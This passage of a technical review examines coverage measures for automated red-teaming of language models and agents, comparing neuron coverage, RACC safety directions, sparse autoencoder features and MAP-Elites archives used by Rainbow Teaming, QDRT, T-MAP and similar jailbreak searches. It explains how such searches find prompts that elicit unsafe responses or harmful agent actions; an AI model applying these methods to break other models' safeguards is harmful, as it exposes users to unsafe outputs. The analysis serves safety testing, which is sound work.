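The errors per second can be calculated from the other two columns. Using all three criteria increased the share of mutants that caused errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a relative increase of 29%. The abstract gives the difference as 4.56 percentage points, which matches the table, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which does not.

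This comparison gives each method the same number of mutants but not the same time. If the times cover the whole run, neuron coverage alone found errors more than twice as fast as the three criteria together. Random mutation does less work per mutant than any guided method, so it would presumably have taken no more than 97 seconds. At that speed it could have made at least 27,000 mutants in 265 seconds and, at the same success rate, found about 4,300 errors. If the times cover only the extra work for coverage, the methods' speeds can't be compared without the missing baseline.

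Equal counts are more relevant to an attack search, where the tester has to pay for every response and have a judge read it. Even there, computing coverage can take noticeable time. On the generation tasks, Ren and colleagues measured how far the mutants lowered BLEU, a score for the overlap between the model's output and a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random mutation, by 7.56% to 7.94% with one coverage criterion, and by 10.65% with all three. The running time was 2,146 seconds with neuron coverage and 7,702 seconds with all three criteria.

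The baseline may also exaggerate the benefit of coverage. Random mutation only altered the original texts, while the guided fuzzer could also alter its earlier mutants. Texts altered several times are further from the original and may confuse a model more easily, regardless of why they were kept. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of mutants, chosen at random. The fuzzer also keeps more mutants with three criteria than with one, because an increase in any of them is enough.

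### When harmless prompts raise coverage most

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tested neuron criteria as a baseline for their own method, which measures safety-related directions in a model's activations instead of individual neurons. They used three models with about 7 billion parameters each and five criteria: neuron coverage, top-k coverage, top-k patterns, TensorFuzz clusters and covariance. Their starting set contained harmful requests from one of two benchmarks, SorryBench or ORBench. They added further prompts of four kinds and averaged the increase in coverage over the models and criteria:

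| Added prompts | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.75% | 7.90% |
| Rewordings of requests already in the set | 7.77% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.56% | 43.26% |
| Successful attacks | 9.60% | 12.89% |

On SorryBench, harmless prompts raised all five coverage criteria more than successful attacks did, and on average more than twice as much. The gains varied widely between criteria. Neuron coverage had already reached 0.99, so it could hardly rise, and it gained 0.56% from harmless prompts and 0.21% from attacks. Top-k patterns gained 41% from harmless prompts and 22% from attacks.

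Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite, with jailbreaks raising coverage most. This is probably because they started with ordinary questions, while Wei and colleagues started with harmful requests. In both experiments, coverage rose most for the prompts that differed most from those already in the set.

An attack search starts with attacks, so it resembles the second experiment. Neuron coverage would therefore tend to reward mutants that have drifted to a harmless subject such as gardening, as coverage by topic would.

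Wei and colleagues also tested coverage as a way to choose prompts. They mixed useful harmful requests with an equal number of rewordings and harmless prompts, then ranked groups of prompts by how much coverage each would add. A ranking scored higher if the useful prompts came earlier, and a random order would score about 0.5. Neuron criteria did worse than random, scoring 0.34 on SorryBench and 0.40 on ORBench.

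The result improved when all the candidates were attack attempts, 70% of which had failed. Ranking them by neuron criteria scored 0.56 for finding the successful ones early, slightly better than chance. Neuron coverage may therefore help a little in choosing among mutants, if the search can first reliably remove those that no longer contain the original request.

### Neuron coverage as a guide for attack searches

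Neuron coverage requires no extra calls to the target model if the tester can read activations during the normal run. Measuring at the last prompt token can save time, because those activations are available before the model generates a response. A search could create many mutants, measure them all, and generate full responses only for the most promising. But the tester needs access to the model's parameters, which rules out models available only through a paid service.

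Sampling is also not much of a problem if the tester measures activations on the prompt, before the model samples any words. Activations during the response depend on which words were sampled, so they can differ between runs.

Rewording causes more trouble because paraphrases also tend to increase coverage. Zhou and colleagues counted a prompt as new only if it increased coverage by more than the average paraphrase did. On Llama 2, this rule kept 97.8% of jailbreaks and rejected 83.4% of paraphrases. If the same error rate applied to 500 harmless rewordings from a fuzzer, the rule would admit 83 of them. At the error rate for Pythia, it would admit 137.

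Without such a minimum, the detailed criteria hardly saturate. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers, and recording even one set of 4,096 outputs from each gives about 131,000 neurons. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, 5,000 texts with harmless changes increased boundary coverage by 0.216 on models that only generate text. With 131,000 neurons, that would be more than 28,000 newly covered neurons, or between five and six per text. A fuzzer that admits any mutant that increases coverage would probably admit most of these texts.

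Top-k patterns are an even worse measure of coverage because there are so many of them. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, recording only the top neuron in each layer allows more than 10¹¹⁵ patterns. The 1,500 ordinary questions that Zhou and colleagues sent to Llama 2 produced 1,500 different patterns in the attention layers, so a fuzzer that keeps any input with a new pattern would have kept every question.

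A low threshold causes the opposite problem, because neuron coverage can reach 100%, after which no mutant can count as new. This happened in Ren and colleagues' tests on the small model BERT at *t* = 0.25. The same threshold can also give very different results on one model. With *t* = 0.25 on Llama 2, Zhou and colleagues measured neuron coverage of 0.51 in the attention layers, while Wei and colleagues, using other prompts and a different set-up, measured 0.99. A tester would have to choose the threshold separately for each model and each part of the model measured, using trial prompts that include attacks the model refuses.

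The criteria may be more useful for judging how varied a set of tests is. Ren and colleagues compared varied sets of texts with less varied ones made by repeatedly altering a few originals. On classification tasks, the criteria ranked the sets correctly by variety in 26 of 33 cases, and by how balanced their categories were in 30 of 33. But these were ordinary categories, such as types of news. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of harm categories in a set of 100 prompts from two to ten, coverage under the neuron criteria rose by only 1.12% on average. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a search has tried many kinds of harmful request.

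There is little evidence on whether neuron coverage can detect partial progress. Zhou and colleagues' search experiment suggests it might, because the guided search could build on prompts that had failed. But they did not report whether the seeds behind the later successes had raised coverage more than other refused prompts, or whether those seeds had just moved further from the original five. A tester with an open model could find out by logging activations and tracing successful attacks back through their ancestors, as with software coverage.

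## Safety-related directions and learned features as coverage

Neuron coverage rises for almost any unfamiliar prompt, including a harmless one. A tester could instead count only the model's safety-related activity, but would first have to identify it. RACC, which Wei and colleagues compared with the neuron criteria, identifies it using a small set of harmful prompts. A tester could also count features learned by a second network, or single neurons chosen for what they respond to.

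### How RACC finds its directions

RACC works with a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and RACC looks for a few useful directions in that space:

1. The tester collects 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm to be tested. This is the calibration set.
2. The tester runs the model on each prompt and records its hidden state. Wei and colleagues did this at layers 15 to 18 of 32 and averaged the coverage over these layers.
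3. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the 100 states differ most. It then finds the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64.
4. A new prompt *x* gets a score on each direction *j*:

*fⱼ*(*x*) = *vⱼ* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the prompt's hidden state, *μ* is the average state of the calibration prompts, and *vⱼ* is the direction. The score measures how far the prompt's state lies from the average along that direction.

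On Vicuna, several of the first ten directions matched recognisable subjects: deception, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. This is expected because the calibration set contains only harmful prompts. The analysis finds how these prompts differ from each other, and they probably differ most in subject. The procedure does not look for differences between harmful and harmless prompts, or between refusals and violations. An attack search that mutates one request keeps the subject fixed, so RACC's directions may do little to distinguish its mutants.

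### Six criteria, with an example

Three of the criteria treat each direction on its own. The simplest is:

feature coverage = (directions on which at least one prompt scores above 5) / 64

The other two adapt neuron criteria. One counts the directions that ranked among the two highest for at least one prompt. The other divides each direction's range into ten sections and counts the sections that the prompts have hit.

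A fourth criterion counts pairs:

pair coverage = (pairs of directions on which one prompt scores above 2.5 on both) / 2,016

The pair criterion addresses the gap in neuron coverage that the clown example revealed.

The last two criteria use clusters. RACC sorts the calibration prompts into 32 groups with similar scores and records the centre of each group:

cluster coverage = (clusters whose centre is the nearest one for at least one prompt) / 32

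Boundary coverage is the share of clusters with at least one prompt that is closer to that cluster's centre than to any other, but more than 8 units away from it.

As a small illustration, take three directions and three clusters. Each cluster's centre scores 6 on one direction and 0 on the others. The tester runs five prompts in order:

| Prompt | Deception | Harassment | Weapons | Feature coverage | Pair coverage | Cluster coverage |
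|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a request about deception | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| B: a rewording of A | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| C: deception used to harass | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D: a request about weapons | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| E: a question about a recipe | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

The rewording adds no coverage, as intended, and only pair coverage registers the combination in C. But the recipe question completes the cluster coverage, because every prompt is assigned to the nearest cluster centre, however far away, and the one nearest the recipe question happens to be harassment.

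These criteria suit a small query budget better than neuron criteria. Feature coverage can admit at most 64 mutants and cluster coverage at most 32, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model has at least 131,000 neurons to cover. But the thresholds don't transfer between models. On Qwen 2.5, the starting set already had feature coverage of 0.99 and pair coverage of 1.00, so hardly any later prompt could count as new. Wei and colleagues also describe a version that sets the thresholds from the calibration prompts, for example at the 90th percentile of those prompts' scores.

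### Synonyms, harmless prompts and attacks

Wei and colleagues put RACC through the same test as the neuron criteria, adding four kinds of prompt to a set of harmful requests. Coverage rose by these amounts, averaged over RACC's six criteria and the three models:

| Added prompts | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.82% | 11.02% |
| Rewordings of requests already in the set | 1.74% | 6.74% |
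| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 2.68% |
| Successful attacks | 7.67% | 17.89% |

Adding harmless prompts had raised coverage under the neuron criteria by 22% and 43%, a problem that RACC largely solves. When harmless prompts replaced part of the set instead, RACC's coverage fell by 4.9% on SorryBench and 9.6% on ORBench. RACC's coverage also increases with the variety of harms. In sets of 100 prompts, it rose by 52% when the number of harm categories went from two to ten, while coverage under the neuron criteria barely changed.

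Coverage handles rewordings less well. On ORBench, they raised it about 60% as much as entirely new requests did. The criterion based on each prompt's two highest-scoring directions was the least reliable, because every prompt has such directions, even a harmless one. Under this criterion, coverage on ORBench rose by 15.4% for rewordings and 8.8% for harmless prompts.

The evidence that RACC coverage rises more for successful attacks than for plain harmful requests is also mixed. On SorryBench, attacks raised it by an average of less than two percentage points more than plain requests did, and they raised coverage on the neuron criteria more (9.6%) than on RACC. On Vicuna, four of RACC's six criteria rose less for attacks than for plain requests. Further tests on Vicuna with different thresholds showed the same pattern. At the default settings, attacks raised coverage less than plain requests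 did in 10 of 12 comparisons, although the accompanying text says the opposite about the single-direction criteria.

Some of this is probably noise from the choice of prompts. The paper reports results for Vicuna on SorryBench at the default settings four times. Averaged over the six criteria, the attacks' lead over ordinary harmful requests is 0.01, 4.4, 0.3 and −3.0 percentage points, so RACC doesn't reliably rank attacks higher on this model and benchmark. The lead is larger on Llama 2 and Qwen with ORBench, at about 8 and 9 points.

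### Ranking prompts, and the missing mutation loop

Wei and colleagues also used RACC to rank the mixed pool of useful requests, rewordings and harmless prompts, batch by batch. Halfway through the ranking on SorryBench, 70% of the prompts selected by RACC were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria and about 50% for a random order. On ORBench, the figures were 67% for RACC and 38% for the neuron criteria.

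The pool that contained only attack attempts is closer to an attack search. On that pool, RACC scored 0.66 for finding the successful attempts early, compared with 0.56 for the neuron criteria. Halfway through, RACC had found 110 successes on average, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria. RACC had also reached 37 of SorryBench's 44 harm categories, while the neuron criteria had reached 33.

This is the best evidence that RACC could help guide a search, but the task was easier than a fuzzer's. Each batch came from a single harm category, so a ranking could do well by favouring categories in which the model often complies. A fuzzer working on one request has to choose among individual mutants in the same category.

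Wei and colleagues tested RACC only on fixed sets of prompts that nobody had altered to score well, not inside a mutation loop. A fuzzer keeps and mutates the prompts that score well, so small errors in the signal can grow. Two of RACC's top-scoring prompts show how this might happen. In one starting set, the prompt that added most to pair coverage was a question about protecting users' data from hackers, and the one that added most to boundary coverage was an ordinary question about sex. Neither is a harmful request, but a fuzzer using these criteria would have made both into seeds.

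Xu and colleagues' NeuronFuzz uses an internal safety signal in a fuzzing loop, but the signal ranks candidates by a score, so it acts as a distance rather than coverage.

### Harms outside the calibration set

A calibration set can contain only harms that the tester has thought of. Wei and colleagues measured the effect of this limit by dividing ORBench's ten categories into five pairs and calibrating RACC on one pair at a time. They then compared sets of 100 prompts, each set drawn from two categories. When only one of the two was in the calibration set, coverage was 10% lower than when both were. When neither was, coverage was 25% lower, and 34% lower on the pair and cluster criteria.

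They present this as a strength because it means that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. It also makes RACC less useful to a tester looking for unknown harms, although the unfamiliar categories still reached three quarters of the coverage. A prompt about an unforeseen kind of harm and a prompt about gardening may both add little coverage, and RACC gives the tester no way to tell them apart.

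Boundary coverage is used to find prompts far from every known cluster. This seems to suit it to unforeseen harms, but harmless prompts are also far from the clusters. When Wei and colleagues doubled the distance threshold to 16 on Vicuna and ORBench, harmless prompts raised boundary coverage by 52.5% and successful attacks raised it by 42.5%. Only about three of the 32 clusters were covered at the start, so each gain amounts to one or two clusters, but the results give no sign that distance from known harms helps identify new ones.

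Even for known harms, RACC assumes that each direction represents one concept and that a higher score means more of it. Hewitt (2026) gives reasons to doubt both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The experiments involve steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one task but whose sum produced an unrelated one. If ordinary prompts behave this way, different scores on one direction could mean different things, and a pair of directions could mean something other than both concepts together. However, Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to behave this way, so the experiments show that such cases exist but don't show that they are common.

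### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal state accurately as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many of the features it learns respond to one recognisable thing. In *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one feature responded to questions about robbery and burglary, and another responded to the word "According".

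Li and colleagues use these features as a coverage measure for training data:

feature activation coverage = (relevant features that the new data activates) / (relevant features that a large reference collection activates)

A language model reads a summary of the text that activates each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. For each relevant feature that the data lacks, another model writes a few candidate texts. The method picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then prompts the writing model for more texts with both as examples. It keeps the new texts that activate the feature above a threshold.

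This is a coverage-guided loop, and it worked well for its purpose. Across datasets used to train detectors of toxic requests, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the detector's accuracy. That correlation could have other causes, but Li and colleagues also fixed the dataset at 200 texts and varied only the share of missing features it covered. Accuracy rose steadily as that share went from 30% to 100%. On an instruction-following test, 2,000 texts made this way did as well as 300,000 from an earlier method.

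Filling a gap in the training data is useful in itself for a detector, which benefits from training on an example of every kind of toxic request, but a new feature helps an attack search only if it leads towards a violation. Li and colleagues did not test whether it does. Their reference collection also serves the same purpose as RACC's calibration set, so a kind of harm missing from it can't count as a gap. They also acknowledge that features from a single layer may be insufficient for complex reasoning, which depends on several layers.

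If the tester drops the reference collection and counts every feature, saturation becomes a problem. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features that a growing set of prompts activates at least once. Several autoencoders at the model's first layer passed 99% after roughly ten thousand prompts, while those at deeper layers stayed lower. Some features at deeper layers are very rare, and some may never activate, like code that no input can reach. A search with 500 queries would be far from activating every feature, so a large share of its mutants might count as new.

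Features can also fail to respond when they should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a given feature, and checked whether the feature responded. Most features usually responded, but of 1,347 features with a clear meaning, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters confirmed that the new texts were similar enough to the originals. An uncovered feature therefore doesn't prove that the tests have missed a concept. The problem was worse in larger autoencoders, so a finer list of features may be less dependable.

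A defence against jailbreaks suggests how an attack search might select features. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak template around it. They measured features only on the words of the request itself and kept those that shifted consistently in either direction. They dropped features that changed in more than 95% of cases, because these probably reflect the style of the templates. Pushing the remaining features back towards their normal values made four models more resistant to jailbreaks, including kinds of attack not used to select the features. Effective protection often required adjusting tens to hundreds of features.

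A list of that length would suit a few hundred queries. Measuring on the words of the request would also exclude mutants that have drifted to another subject, because they would no longer contain the request. This method works for fuzzers such as GPTFuzzer, which insert an unchanged question into a template, but not for those that reword the question.

The search would have to count features that weaken as well as those that strengthen. A jailbreak may work partly by suppressing a feature that normally marks a request as harmful, and a record of newly activated features would not show this. Assogba and colleagues selected their features to prevent attacks, so it is still unknown whether refused mutants that shift some of these features are closer to success.

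### Do single neurons mix concepts?

The case for directions and features depends largely on the idea that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and Wei and colleagues proposed RACC partly because neurons are entangled. Several works from 2026 challenge this idea.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the figures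 depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, a neuron with consistent output may still not be enough for measuring coverage. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A tester who had already asked about the Gospel would therefore record no new coverage from a question about cracking passwords.

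The disagreement may come partly from looking at different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack extra concepts into the hidden states that pass between layers, but not into the neurons within a layer. RACC reads those hidden states, so it would need to separate the concepts packed there even if Linsefors is right about neurons.

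In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in parts of a large model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the strongest 3% of its activations at either end of its range. A single low threshold for every neuron therefore mostly records activity that has little effect, and it misses strong negative activations. A tester could instead count strong positive and strong negative activations separately, using thresholds based on each neuron's own range.

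There would still be many neurons to count. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest about 286,000. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's estimate of 90%.

More interpretable neurons would not fix the neuron criteria either. A neuron that responds only to gardening is easy to understand, but activating it still counts as new coverage when a mutation changes the subject to gardening. The tester therefore has to choose which neurons to count.

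Coverage units are easier to choose when their meanings are clear. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by reading descriptions of what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar texts, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A tester could use them as coverage units without training an autoencoder or collecting calibration prompts. The selection would still depend on which harms the tester thought to look for. A neuron that detects a harmful subject would also respond in much the same way to every mutant of one request.

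## Behaviour categories as coverage

Neuron, direction and feature coverage require access to a model's activations. A tester who sees only prompts and responses can instead sort prompts into categories, such as the type of harm and the style of the request, and record which categories the search has reached. The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions of different kinds rather than a single best one.

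### How MAP-Elites works

A robot designer might want the fastest possible robot for every combination of height and weight. MAP-Elites keeps a grid, called an archive, with height along one side and weight along the other. Each cell holds the fastest robot found so far with that height and weight. In an attack search, the sides can be the type of harm and the style of the prompt, and a judge can supply the score. The search then goes like this:

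1. The tester chooses the properties that define the grid, known as descriptors, and divides each into categories.
2. The search puts a few initial prompts into the cells they belong to.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and mutates the prompt in it.
4. It sends the mutant to the target model, and the judge scores the response.
5. A classifier decides which cell the mutant belongs to.
6. If that cell is empty, or if the mutant scores higher than the cell's occupant, the mutant takes the cell. Otherwise the search discards it.

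Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the query budget runs out.

Suppose the grid has three types of harm and three styles. The judge gives scores from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more is a violation. The search starts from one prompt about fraud, written as role play, which scores 2. It then makes six mutants:

| Mutant | Parent | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial prompt | Weapons, role play | 1 | Kept (cell was empty) |
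| 2 | Initial prompt | Privacy, role play | 3 | Kept (cell was empty) |
| 3 | Initial prompt | Fraud, role play | 1 | Discarded (occupant scores 2) |
| 4 | Mutant 2 | Privacy, hypothetical | 5 | Kept (cell was empty) |
| 5 | Mutant 4 | Fraud, hypothetical | 4 | Kept (cell was empty) |
| 6 | Mutant 5 | Fraud, hypothetical | 8 | Kept (replaces mutant 5) |

The archive now holds these scores:

| | Role play | Hypothetical | Technical language |
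|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | 2 | 8 | – |
| **Privacy** | 3 | 5 | – |
| **Weapons** | 1 | – | – |

A pool that admitted only successes would have discarded mutants 1 to 5, including the three that led to the violation. A search that kept a mutant only if it beat the best score so far would have discarded mutant 5, which scored lower than its parent. MAP-Elites kept mutant 5 because it competed only with prompts in its own cell.

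Mouret and Clune found similar detours when they evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns. They traced four networks in the final archive back through their ancestors, which often came from distant parts of the grid. MAP-Elites also found a better single network than an evolutionary algorithm that optimised only the score. The results were preliminary, and the task is known to mislead searches that follow only the score.

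### Cells compared with edges

An archive works much like AFL's list of favoured seeds, but it keeps the best prompt for each cell instead of the best seed for each edge.

A program's edges come from its code, and AFL records an edge only when the program takes it. The tester, however, chooses the cells of an archive. A cell defined by harm and style describes the prompt, not the model's response, so a search could fill all nine cells with prompts that received the same refusal.

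*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) therefore distinguishes two measures. Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search has tested at least one candidate. Exploit coverage is the share in which it has found a working attack. In the example above, visitation coverage is 5/9 and exploit coverage is 1/9.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first work to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Its grid has ten risk categories and ten attack styles, so the archive holds at most 100 prompts.

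Rainbow Teaming picks the mutant's cell in advance, usually one with a low score. A language model rewrites the parent prompt to fit that cell's type of harm and then its style. If the wording is still too close to the parent's, the search discards the mutant without testing it. Otherwise, a judge model compares the target's response to the mutant with its response to the prompt already in the cell and decides which response is less safe.

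Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores partly because every fixed scale has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, no later prompt can score higher. Comparisons may also help when every response is a refusal, if the judge can tell which of two refusals reveals more.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B produced unsafe responses, according to GPT-4. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. These are averages over three runs. They cover only the final archive, which keeps only the winner in each cell, so the success rate among all the prompts sent may have been much lower. The search worked in batches of 16 to 64 prompts, so if each iteration was one batch, a run sent at least 32,000 prompts.

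Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with two simpler searches on Llama 2. One generated every prompt from scratch, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cells. Rainbow Teaming did better than both, which supports the idea that a prompt from one cell can help find attacks for another.

A separate experiment, which looked for trivia questions that the model answered wrongly, suggests how much it helps to use earlier questions as stepping stones. Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the cells with an average score of 0.91, while writing every question from scratch filled 90% with an average of 0.79, so most of the coverage came from asking for each category by name.

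The choice of judge had a larger effect. In a test on 100 specific harmful requests, one classifier counted a success for 41 and another for only 7. PAIR, an attack that repeatedly refines a prompt for one request, used the same rewriting model and succeeded on 11 according to the first classifier and 1 according to the second. PAIR therefore ranked lower under both.

Testing a retrained model on old archives, even ones left out of training, can also make it look safer than it is. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on prompts from 12 archives, and the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

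*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. It admits a prompt if the judge model gives at least a 60% probability that the response is unsafe, which is close to success-only admission with category labels. Against one model, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts in 1,000 iterations, while Rainbow Teaming's archive held 100, and the variety of wording was about the same in both. However, the two searches probably did not have equal budgets, because RainbowPlus produces up to 20 candidates per iteration.

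### Training attackers with an archive

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use an archive to train language models that write attacks. Their method, QDRT, has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, which gives 154 cells. Four attacker models each specialise in some of the styles. An attacker receives a cell as its assignment, and its reward is

reward = P(right risk category) × P(right style) × P(unsafe response)

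with all three probabilities coming from judge models. An unsafe response to a prompt in the wrong style therefore earns little. The archive stores many prompts per cell for the attackers to learn from.

Ren-Jian Wang and colleagues report the share of cells filled and the total score, which adds up the highest unsafe probability in each cell. Both are averages over five runs on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column divides the total score by the number of filled cells.

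| Method | Cells filled | Total score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| Ruby Teaming (a variant with a memory) | 58% | 45.5 | 0.51 |
| REINFORCE (trains for unsafe responses) | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNets (trains for varied attacks) | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

QDRT's lead over the other two training methods comes entirely from filling more cells, since its average score per filled cell is no higher than theirs. Filling more cells is still useful, because the cells that other methods miss may be the hardest to attack. But a cell counts as filled whatever its score, so the 96% coverage includes cells without a working attack.

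The archive explains only part of the result. Before any reinforcement learning, an attacker trained to write prompts for a named cell filled 75% of the grid. QDRT also trained its attackers on prompts that PAIR had strengthened, whereas Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from ordinary benchmark prompts. In tests on three smaller models, adding the archive improved both measures, and rewarding attackers for hitting their assigned cells improved them further.

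### Agents and their tools

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a web browser. It may accept a harmful request and still fail to carry it out, so *T-MAP* (2026) uses four levels of success: the agent refused, its tool calls failed, it completed part of the harmful task, or it completed all of it. A rule that counted only full success would treat the first three levels alike.

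The grid has eight risk categories and eight styles. The main experiment tested an agent based on GPT-5-mini in five environments, with 300 prompts for each method in each environment, except that writing one prompt per cell took only 64. The results are averages over the five environments:

| Method | Archive prompts refused | Archive prompts fully carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One new prompt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% |
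| Repeated new prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% |
| Refining each cell's own prompt | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Mutating prompts across cells, as in Rainbow Teaming | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% |

Mutating across cells did twice as well as refining within them, even though only the refining method was given an analysis of what had gone wrong. This is good evidence for stepping stones at a budget of a few hundred queries.

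T-MAP adds such an analysis to mutation across cells. It also keeps a graph of the agent's steps from one tool to the next and counts how often each one succeeded or failed. This graph is the closest thing in these searches to AFL's edge map, because it records what the agent did. Removing the graph reduced the share of attacks fully carried out from 58% to 46%. T-MAP uses the graph only to guide mutations, but a fuzzer could also use it for admission, keeping any prompt that makes the agent take a new step between tools.

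### Evolving strategies instead of text

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) mutates a short description of a prompt instead of its text. The description names a strategy, an optional second strategy, a way of encoding the text and a persona, and templates turn it into a prompt. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. A run of 30 generations with 30 candidates each allows 900 queries.

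The search filled 36 of the 216 cells (16.7%) and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. The low coverage may be due more to the grid than to the search. Because templates produce the prompts, strategy and encoding largely determine prompt length, so many cells may be impossible to fill. Mouret and Clune define coverage as a share of the cells that can be filled, but a tester rarely knows that number.

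Mitra did not compare the method with another search. There are only 36 combinations of main strategy and encoding, so 900 queries would be enough to try each one 25 times without evolution.

The scores came from a check for refusal phrases, which gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and more for compliance. Mitra read 50 responses and estimated that the check had misclassified about 12%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, the best score for every strategy was 0.4. A new prompt replaces the one in a cell only if it scores higher, so a cell that had reached 0.4 could no longer change. Filling more cells doesn't help a search improve if the scoring method can't rank the prompts in them.

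### Species instead of cells

A search can also form its own groups. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) sort similar prompts into "species" during the search and use the species to choose parents. They compare prompts in two ways, by the distance between their embeddings and with a model that estimates whether each prompt logically implies the other.

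They also tried two ways of forming species. Leader-follower grouping puts a prompt in a species if the prompt is close enough to that species' best member. Incremental DBSCAN links prompts in chains, so two very different prompts can share a species if a series of similar prompts connects them.

Each version had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, all starting from the same 50 prompts. The score is a moderation model's rating of the response from 0 to 1, with a penalty for refusals:

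| Comparison | Grouping | Median number of species | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader-follower | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader-follower | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | – | 0.60 |

Chains had higher medians than leader-follower grouping, but the evidence that they are better is weak. The 95% interval for their advantage included zero both with embeddings (−0.113 to 0.215) and with implication (−0.004 to 0.315). Having more species also did not reliably make the best prompts more varied.

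The groups themselves differed much more clearly. In a separate test on 3,139 prompts, 1.7% of the prompts in species formed from chains of embeddings were off-topic for their species. With chains of implication, the figure was 80.6%, because one huge species contained prompts on many subjects. During the searches, this version scored as well as any other, but many of its best prompts were variations on a few initial ones.

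A tester who lets the search form its own groups still has to choose a measure of similarity and a cutoff, and a poor choice may not show up in the score.

### Harms that nobody listed

A search with a fixed grid can report only on the grid's categories. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery." The choice of axes matters as much as the choice of categories. *CART* (2026), for example, crosses types of risk with the capabilities a prompt exercises, so its empty cells show different gaps from those in a grid of risks and styles.

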